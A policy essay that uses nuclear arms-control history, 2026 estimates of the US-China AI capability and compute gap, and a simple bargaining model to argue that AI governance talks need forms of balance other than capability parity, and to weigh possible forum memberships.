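Balance within the forum means that no state or bloc controls the agenda, the chair or the text. The rules alone can give a weak state this kind of balance. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but its veto in the UN Security Council let it block an American plan that ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission supported.

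### The argument for waiting

The claim that parity must come first appears in China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from the weeks before the Beijing summit of May 2026. Its author casts China in the role of the Soviet Union and concludes from nuclear history that "a credible conversation on governance and control" will be impossible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Credible here seems to mean that each side could believe the other's commitments. The essay gives the claim one sentence and no supporting argument, but a defender could reconstruct one:

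1. The weaker side reads any limit as a way to freeze its inferiority, so it refuses.
2. The stronger side sees no need to concede anything that would change the weaker side's mind.
3. Parity removes both obstacles, because equal limits then cost both sides about the same and neither expects to win by carrying on.
4. Agreement on control therefore follows parity and does not come before it.

The weaker country has reason to fear a freeze. If two countries stop building when one has ten times as much as the other, the ratio stays at ten to one. The weaker government also has to trust that its rival will not use the advantage later, and it has few ways to punish a breach. Researchers who look for lessons in nuclear history often make the same point. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare the two technologies. One of them, by Boudreaux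 and colleagues, concludes that a proposal that locks in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals.

The stronger side is also understandably reluctant, because its lead already gives it some of the security that an agreement would provide. To get an agreement, it would have to give up a visible advantage for a promise it may not be able to verify, and then defend that decision at home.

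The strict version of the argument is easy to test, because a single agreement on control between clearly unequal powers would refute it. A defender could fall back on a looser version, that such agreements are rare or don't last, which a few cases can only make more or less likely. The claim is also about control, and nothing in the China Books Review essay supports putting off talks altogether. The essayist wanted the May summit to settle several things before parity, including a pause for defenders to catch up whenever a new model crosses an agreed capability threshold, with China promising the same restraint if it ever took the lead.

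Two other writers use the same Cold War history to reach different conclusions. McGuire expects China to accept limits once it has fallen further behind. Ferguson agrees that the Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and the United States might strike first. The three disagree about whether weakness makes a government avoid limits or seek them, and there are historical examples of both.

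### The cases and the numbers

| Agreement | Relative strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan's battle fleet was about three-fifths the size of the American or the British | Agreed; Japan gave notice to leave in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States: nine atomic weapons. Soviet Union: none | Failed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States: about 28,100 warheads. Soviet Union: about 4,200 | Agreed |
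| SALT I, 1972 | United States: about 26,500 warheads. Soviet Union: about 14,500, but with more missile launchers | Agreed |

The American warhead figures come from counts that the US government has declassified. The Soviet figures are less certain because they are estimates, which Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Still, no plausible error would change which country had more warheads in 1963.

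### Monopoly in 1946, rough parity in 1972

Together, the failure of 1946 and the success of 1972 make the best case for the parity argument. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would take over all dangerous nuclear work and control the raw materials. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN, had taken most of it from an earlier American report but added penalties. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, he wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The earlier report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union.

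Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons. The two governments then argued over whether a complete control system should come before any ban, as Washington wanted, or after it, as Moscow wanted. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) for 14 February include Gromyko's complaint that the American proposals sought a monopoly for one country, which he said could not last. He also objected that the United States kept making bombs while it negotiated, and he called this a means of putting political pressure on other nations. His objections express the fear of being kept permanently inferior, though the Soviet government was already working to end its inferiority.

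Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal archive. He and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still gave the UN talks careful attention. When the Americans attacked the Soviet proposals for lacking international control, Stalin approved an addition calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies. He may never have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, the weaker side would not stop and did not expect the stronger side to give up its weapons, much as the parity argument predicts.

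But the American monopoly was only one of several obstacles. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough on its own. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust between them had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that influential Americans had seriously considered giving up the monopoly, so the stronger side was less united than the parity argument assumes.

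Gromyko also objected on the grounds of balance within the forum. He argued that if the Council dropped the veto for punishments, it would be assuming from the start that the great powers were the most likely violators. According to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he predicted that the control body would have a majority whose goodwill towards the Soviet Union could not be counted on, and that it might make one-sided decisions. Even with a hundred bombs, the Soviet Union could have made the same objection and probably would have done so.

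The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years at unequal levels. The Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers, existing or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. The ceilings for submarine launchers were 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States.

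The United States accepted fewer launchers because it had at least twice as many strategic warheads, a much larger bomber force and no programme that would have added launchers before the freeze expired. Parity in 1972 was a judgement that different kinds of strength roughly offset one another. Many in Congress disliked that judgement, and Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower numbers than the Soviet Union. The two governments settled on equal totals in the next round. This suggests that visible equality helps get an agreement accepted at home, even when negotiators can do without it.

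The timing fits the parity argument well. Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on missiles in early 1967, when the Soviet Union was far behind in land-based launchers and building them fast. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was unreceptive when they met that June. The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate a year later, and by the time the talks opened in November 1969 it had about as many land-based launchers as the United States.

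But other things had changed in the same years. Both sides could now count silos and submarines by satellite, which neither could have done in 1946, and in both agreements they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". Missile defence looked expensive and easy to overwhelm. Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972, and Moscow had reason to fear closer ties between its two rivals. All four kinds of balance were also present. The forces were roughly equal, and each country could destroy the other. Each had a programme that the other wanted to stop, the Americans in missile defence and the Soviets in missiles. With only two parties, neither could outvote the other. SALT is therefore evidence that an agreement can follow parity, but because all four kinds of balance were present, it can't establish which kind mattered.

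### Unequal powers in 1963 and 1922

The test ban is the hardest case for the view that parity must come first. On 5 August 1963, about six weeks after Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The American nuclear stockpile was nearly seven times the size of the Soviet one. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would prolong American technological superiority, because it left only underground testing, in which the United States had more experience. On the parity argument, that prospect should have led Moscow to refuse the treaty.

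Moscow had several reasons to sign. The Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war ten months earlier, and both leaders wanted to reduce the danger. The two countries were mutually vulnerable, since even a small part of the Soviet arsenal could have destroyed American cities. Fallout from tests had become a political problem in many countries. The Soviet Union had also just finished a large series of tests and could continue testing underground, so the treaty restricted it less than the ratio of warheads suggests.

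Two weaker powers, France and China, did refuse to sign. France had first tested a bomb only in 1960, China had not yet tested one, and both wanted to test in the atmosphere. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. The fear of being locked into inferiority was real in 1963, but it was strongest in the countries that still needed the tests the treaty banned. The Soviet Union signed even though it was well behind the United States. This suggests a different version of the parity argument, in which the weaker side must have enough for its own purposes before it will accept a limit, but does not need to be equal.

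All three governments went on building and testing weapons after the test ban, so a defender of parity could reply that it hardly counts as control. But by the same standard, SALT I is weak evidence for their argument, because it left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, which they did.

The naval treaty of 1922 went further than either, because it required navies to scrap ships. Five countries signed it in Washington on 6 February. It also limited the total replacement tonnage of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the measure of naval power. The limits were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted even lower limits.

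Japan asked the conference for 70 percent of the American figure and settled for 60. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. The navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. A limit of 60 percent was better for Japan than a race that might have left it with less than half the American figure. The parity argument rests on the assumption that the weaker side expects to catch up, but a government that expects to fall further behind has a reason to welcome a freeze.

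In return, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. With its fleet concentrated close to home, Japan could be strong locally despite being weaker overall. A balance of leverage helped here. Japan could inflict heavy losses on an American campaign in Asian waters, and the United States could outbuild Japan if the talks failed, although Congress was reluctant to pay for it. There was much less balance within the conference itself. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. He also knew that Japan would accept 60 percent if he held out, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

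Many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult, and over the next decade they gained influence. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed, after almost fifteen years. This is some evidence that unequal agreements do not last. But by 1934 Japan had also occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and military officers had murdered a prime minister, so its government might well have abandoned an equal treaty too.

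### What the cases allow

The strict version of the parity argument is wrong. Clearly unequal powers agreed on limits in 1922 and in 1963, and in both cases the weaker one accepted terms that preserved its inferiority for a time. The Lima commitment on human control of nuclear weapons is a small counterexample involving AI, since China was behind in both AI and warheads when it agreed. Sullivan says that this single sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Beijing is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Because the commitment does not limit anyone's capability, it is evidence against the broad claim that credible commitments need parity, but not evidence about whether arms limits do.

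The looser version of the argument, that inequality makes limits harder to reach, holds when the weaker side still lacks something it considers essential and believes it can get it. This was true of the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963, but not of Japan in 1922, which doubted that it could catch up, or of the Soviet Union in 1963, which had enough weapons to deter an attack. A dialogue's designers would learn more from asking what the weaker government thinks it still needs than from measuring the gap between the powers.

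This may not carry over to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. If there is none, a government may never feel it has enough, and parity could last only until the next model. This is a more serious problem for AI limits than the one in "Before parity", because waiting would not solve it.

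Mutual vulnerability has a somewhat better record than parity in the nuclear cases. It was missing in 1946, when only one side had the bomb, and present in 1963 and 1972. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues also credit it with making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. But vulnerability was not sufficient, because the superpowers could already do each other terrible harm for several years before 1963 and had not agreed on much. They may have had to notice their vulnerability first, which would explain why the agreements came after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Parity was not sufficient either. The two countries were still roughly equal when they signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

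The same history counts against Ferguson's case for talking while China is behind. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union was exposed to an American attack it could not answer, and it hurried to build a bomb. Ferguson replies that Truman's America showed a restraint that today's does not, so Beijing has more to fear. But more fear does not necessarily lead to negotiation. Ferguson himself thinks China might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and China Books Review's essayist expects that the further behind China believes it is, the stronger its incentive for sabotage. One-sided vulnerability is a good reason for the stronger power to offer talks, but the weaker one may not accept.

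All three agreements limited things that other countries could observe from outside, which separates them from the failed Baruch Plan more neatly than parity does. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard, a nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, and a missile silo shows up in satellite photographs. The Baruch Plan would have needed an international authority inside mines, laboratories and factories across the Soviet Union.

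The test ban negotiations offer an unusually good comparison because the balance of power was the same throughout. The governments first tried to ban all tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes to a distant seismograph, so the United States insisted on visits to suspicious sites. It lowered its demand to seven visits a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three, but neither side moved further. That same year, they agreed to ban tests only in the environments they could monitor from a distance. Khrushchev's fear of spies and the Senate's doubts about any full ban also contributed, but the balance of power cannot explain why the partial ban succeeded where the full ban failed.

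Four cases are too few to rank these explanations with any confidence. Three of them involve the same two countries, and historians have written more about the agreements governments signed than about those they never seriously attempted. The importance of observation is also a problem for efforts to limit frontier AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. If they are right, this obstacle would be much the same whether or not China had fully caught up.

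## How balanced the AI powers are, and how much balance each aim needs

China had not fully caught up with the United States by December 2026, but the size of the gap depends on what one measures. Estimates published during the year put Chinese models anywhere from almost level with American ones to nine months behind. The gap in computing power is wider, and in November the United States took a step to widen it further. These gaps matter for a dialogue to the extent that they change the terms the two governments would accept.

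### The gap in model capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model that has led the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

More recently, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag would have been six months if they had required the open model to score higher outright. The estimate doesn't directly compare China with the United States, but the strongest open-weight models of those months, such as Kimi K2.6,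 came from Chinese companies, so it is a reasonable guide to China's position.

The open models were also 8 points behind on the index. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, the leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The lag can therefore be four, six or seven months on the same scores, depending on how one defines catching up.

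The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to attack computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI has only a few such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber.

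In April, the American testing centre CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's results showed the gap widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. It adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But not all of CAISI's own estimates point towards a widening gap. In July, it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was only six months older.

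Other reports say there is hardly any gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent. Percentages like these can make a real lag look trivial. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out three days apart in April and scored about 158 and 152 on Epoch's index. That 4 percent difference represents nearly six months of progress at the recent pace.

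Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, because developers can tune their models to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers who reach a Chinese model through an outside hosting company may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Companies sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so comparisons of released models can miss part of the American lead.

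Rankings also change quickly. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September. That month, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, Chinese companies will find it harder to keep up once American companies block the practice. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

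Most of the careful measurements are consistent with released Chinese models trailing American ones by about half a year. That gap also fits McGuire's view that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reported that he nevertheless thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

### Computing power and the November chip rule

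Computing power is harder to compare by country because companies do not disclose most of what they own. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15 percent. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies have reason to hide their chips.

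Estimates for single models also suggest a large gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released six months later, with about 6 × 10²⁴, less than an eightieth as much. Yet the two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used an unusually large amount of computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5 used perhaps eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored about 2 points higher. Even so, a large American lead in computing power has produced only a short lead in capability.

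The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them, because Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department tried to restrict this with a rule released on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a measure of speed that takes numerical precision into account. Data centres that share work count as one, and a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

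Twelve million units is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By a rough calculation, 750 such chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, which is typical in training, would need more than seven months to perform the operations used to train Kimi K2.5, and about fifty years for Grok 4. A Chinese company can still rent smaller amounts without triggering the rule, but it could not train a frontier model with them in a useful time.

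The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for American-headquartered recipients that report monthly. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Any effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

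Because officials have this discretion, the rule shifts the balance of leverage before it shifts capability. Washington can approve more or fewer licences as relations improve or worsen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has also suggested China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. According to Katten, the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. Bessent's Treasury is therefore running the AI dialogue while it restricts China's computing power, and he will find it hard to convince Beijing that the two are separate.

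### A bargaining model

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. If they agree about who would probably win, some division exists that both prefer to war, however unequal they are. The same reasoning can apply to an AI race that might end in disaster, so a six-month lead or a tenfold advantage in computing power doesn't by itself show whether a deal is possible. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

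- If the two states race, each expects (1 − r)·p·V − r·D.
- If they reach an agreement, each expects (1 − q)·s·V − q·D.

V is the value of the prize, and D is what the state would lose in a disaster. The risk of disaster is r if they race and q if they agree. A state's chance of winning the race is p, and its share of the benefits under an agreement is s. It will accept an agreement that gives it at least as much as racing would, which means that its share must satisfy:

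s ≥ [(1 − r)·p·V − (r − q)·D] / [(1 − q)·V]

Suppose that V and D are both 100, and that an agreement cuts the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent. Equal shares are then worth 0.95 × 50 − 5 = 42.5 to each state. Racing is worth 80p − 20 to a state that puts its chance of winning at p, so a leader accepts equal shares if p is at most about 0.78. If the leader thinks a disaster would do it no harm, D is zero and the limit falls to about 0.59. If D is still 100 but the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.9, it will refuse half the benefits and demand 60 percent.

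The outcome depends on what both sides believe:

| Beliefs | Leader's minimum share | Rival's minimum share | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the leader a 90% chance, and both fear disaster | 60% | 0% | 40 points |
| Both give the leader a 90% chance, and neither fears disaster | 76% | 8% | 16 points |
| The leader puts its own chance at 90% and the rival puts its own at 50%; both fear disaster | 60% | 26% | 14 points |
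| The leader puts its own chance at 90% and the rival puts its own at 50%; neither fears disaster | 76% | 42% | None |

When the two sides agree on the odds of winning, a deal is possible even if the leader is almost certain to win. The imbalance gives the leader better terms, which the rival may find humiliating, but it does not prevent an agreement. Bargaining fails when both sides are optimistic and neither is afraid, because the minimum shares they will accept then add up to more than there is to divide. McGuire describes China as behind but expecting to catch up, which fits one side of that situation. If both sides feared a disaster, they could be just as optimistic and still find terms, so shared fear can substitute for parity in this respect.

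However, this fear matters only if the agreement would make the feared outcome less likely. If an agreement cut the risk only from 20 to 15 percent, a leader that feared disaster would accept equal shares only up to a chance of 0.59, the same limit as for the fearless leader in the earlier example. Governments also have a reason to hide their fear, since a leader that seems unafraid can hold out for 76 percent instead of 60. Officials who exchange views on AI risk may therefore sound calmer than they are.

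Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond to the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, because whoever gets it first could defeat any other military. They reply that anyone who believes this should also believe that losing control of such a system could destroy the country that built it. Governments that understood this, they argue, would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only because they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because each side would hold back if it had good evidence that the other was doing so. But their argument assumes that leaders see the danger, and a president who calls the technology almost completely good may not.

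### When the balance keeps moving

The most important thing missing from the model is time. Suppose the leader accepts a 60 percent share when its chance of winning is 0.9, and the rival then catches up while the agreement is in force. At even odds, the leader would take as little as 26 percent to avoid a race. The rival can now threaten to leave unless it gets a larger share, and the leader's only protection is the rival's earlier promise. A leader that foresees this may prefer to race while it is still ahead. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Better information does not solve it, because the two sides can agree on every number today and still doubt what each other will do later.

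This problem is probably worse for AI than it was for warships, which took years to build. The lag between Chinese and American models has varied by ten months since 2023, and nobody knows how the November chip rule will affect it. The rule also gives Beijing reason to doubt that the terms Washington offers this year will still hold next year. Short, frequently renewed agreements would require less trust, but they would also give each side more chances to leave.

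The model also assumes that the two states can divide the prize. They could share income or access to new medicines, but they could hardly share military dominance. The model includes only two states, so it leaves out third countries that could raise the risk and companies that could publish dangerous weights. It also keeps the risk of racing fixed, although a close race might lead both sides to cut corners. Nobody can convert a six-month lag into a probability of winning, partly because nobody has said what would count as winning.

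### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage balances the AI powers. In their view, no great power can let a rival build superintelligence alone. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and knowing this, no state would dare to begin. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

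Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on developers, then secretly tamper with training runs to make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

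If they are right, a country can be far behind in chips and still restrain the leader, so leverage could be balanced without parity in chips. In the bargaining model, the threat of sabotage lowers the leader's chance of winning, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.75 would make equal shares acceptable.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to stay stable on its own or to last for decades. Each government would have to make clear which steps it was ready to take, so that nobody mistook limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, an understanding that nobody will fortify them, and inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

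The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a saboteur has to act before the danger exists. The saboteur must rely on intelligence about what a model might become, and could easily attack a harmless project or wait too long. Secrecy makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives a saboteur cover. But a victim who cannot recognise sabotage will not be deterred by it, and may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. An incident channel would then be much less useful, because neither side could be sure that a reported accident was not sabotage.

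Sabotage could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman, writing a few months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their strategy, feared that a threatened state would launch a limited attack, believing it could contain the fighting. They argue that a country could race without a serious risk of this if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or think they can still win. Only the last condition seems likely to hold between the United States and China, and it depends on the Chinese confidence that McGuire describes. His plan to extend the American lead would remove that confidence, and by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, China might then attack instead of negotiating.

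The threat of sabotage may well make some governments more cautious. But it is a poor substitute for talks, because clear warnings, inspections and an agreement not to fortify data centres would all require negotiation.

### What balance each aim needs

None of the five aims for a dialogue requires capability parity. Each requires some other kind of balance:

| Aim | Balance it needs | Situation in December 2026 |
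|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Balance within the forum, so that each side can raise its own concerns | Present between two governments, since neither can outvote the other |
| Warning of incidents | Mutual vulnerability | Present, because AI agents can reach computers in any country |
| Shared testing methods | Mutual vulnerability, and testers on both sides who can run the same tests | Partly present; access to models is uneven |
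| Common standards | Balance within the forum, so that neither side writes rules to suit its own companies | Untested |
| Verified limits on development | Mutual vulnerability and a balance of leverage, so that each side can make a breach costly | Uncertain, because both sides' leverage is changing |

Access is uneven because companies in the two countries release their models differently. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without China's help, since anyone can download them. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, which are closed. A joint test of a public model avoids the problem at first, but if the exchange continues, China will probably ask for access that American companies do not want to give.

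Standards can favour one side even when they look neutral. South Korean, Chinese and American texts share a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ operations. On Epoch's estimates, this threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, although the two score about the same. American negotiators might reasonably want a threshold based on what a model can do, but Chinese negotiators might just as reasonably suspect that American officials would choose the tests.

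The size of the capability gap matters most for verified limits, and even there it mainly affects what the leader demands in return for agreeing. Making the agreement last is harder, because throughout its term each side would need to have something it could withhold, such as American chips or Chinese rare earths. If China learned to make enough advanced chips, or the United States found other suppliers of rare earths, one side would lose its means of punishing a breach. An agreement on limits should therefore set a date for revising its terms, early enough that both sides still have leverage.

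## Deciding who sits at the table

Setting a date to revise an agreement is useful only if the members can agree on new terms by then, and each additional member is another government that has to accept them. But if a forum leaves out a country with many advanced chips, companies there can carry on as before. Countries with no frontier developers also have a claim to a seat, because an accident could still harm them.

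### Five possible memberships

Coverage is the easiest thing to estimate. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The underlying data are incomplete, so a difference of a few percentage points between two options means little.

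On these figures, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power. The EU has about 5 percent, and Britain, Russia, Japan, India and everyone else share the remaining 5 percent or so. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the other six G7 members had about 79,000 in total, which gives the G7 as a whole about 80 percent.

| Membership | Parties | Share of computing power | Who can block | Credibility it serves |
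|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China alone | 2 | About 90% | Either one | Between members, who can learn whether the other keeps its word |
| The US, China and invited states | Perhaps 5 to 15 | About 95% with the EU | The US or China; the others only if they have a vote and decisions need consensus | Mainly between members; some legitimacy, depending on who gets an invitation |
| The Security Council's five permanent members | 5 | Somewhat over 90% | Any of the five, if they keep the Council's veto | Between nuclear powers; little legitimacy elsewhere |
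| Like-minded democracies, such as the G7 | 7 | About 80%, or 5% without the US | Any member under consensus; in practice the US | Between members that mostly trust one another already |
| All UN members | 193 | Nearly 100% | Any member where talks need consensus; no single one in a General Assembly vote, which does not bind | Legitimacy with outsiders |

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are a poor choice of group for talks on frontier AI. Adding Britain, France and Russia to the United States and China would increase coverage by at most a few percentage points and create three more possible vetoes. Russia's opposition to language like the Lima commitment suggests it might well use its veto. The group also excludes India, Germany and every country in Africa and Latin America. It makes more sense for talks on nuclear command, because all five members have nuclear weapons.

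A group of like-minded democracies would agree more easily, but nearly all of its coverage of frontier AI would come from the United States. Even a close ally can need Washington's permission to examine a frontier model. In October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. China's absence is a larger problem. An Indian defence adviser argues in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* that a regime without Beijing would become a Western club and invite a rival bloc with Chinese standards. Applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese open-weight models, which rules for Western developers would not cover.

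For most aims, the best starting point is probably the United States and China with a few invited states. This keeps almost all the coverage and lets the organisers choose each guest for what it adds. Computing power should not be the only test for an invitation. The Netherlands has few frontier models but is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Australia would belong in a group on incidents because it has already had an incident.

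### Tiered membership

A forum can also give its members different rights. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three tiers for the network shortly before it first met in November 2024.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, see everything that members share | Take part in all activities, help run the network, keep strong cybersecurity |
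| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun work on AI safety | Join working groups, see selected material, attend decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular working groups or projects | Give expert advice |

The associate tier could also include a country that does serious work on AI safety but that core members are reluctant to work with closely. Adan and colleagues have China in mind. Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park in 2023, when it invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings.

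For this to work, members have to sort their information by risk before they admit a rival. Some of it carries very little risk, such as how a government set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, the software that runs the tests, and its definition of an AI incident. Other information could help someone build a more powerful model, including details of a model's architecture and techniques for drawing out abilities that ordinary use would not reveal. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. An associate could therefore help define an incident without seeing a test for biological weapons. Core members would not get access to unreleased models through the network either, because companies would keep arranging that with individual governments.

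A cautious forum could begin by working with Chinese participants on a fixed-term project. If cooperation went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and members would know more when they planned the next one. The forum could also admit Chinese institutions as observers without admitting the government. One candidate is the Shanghai AI Lab, which has government backing and built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models.

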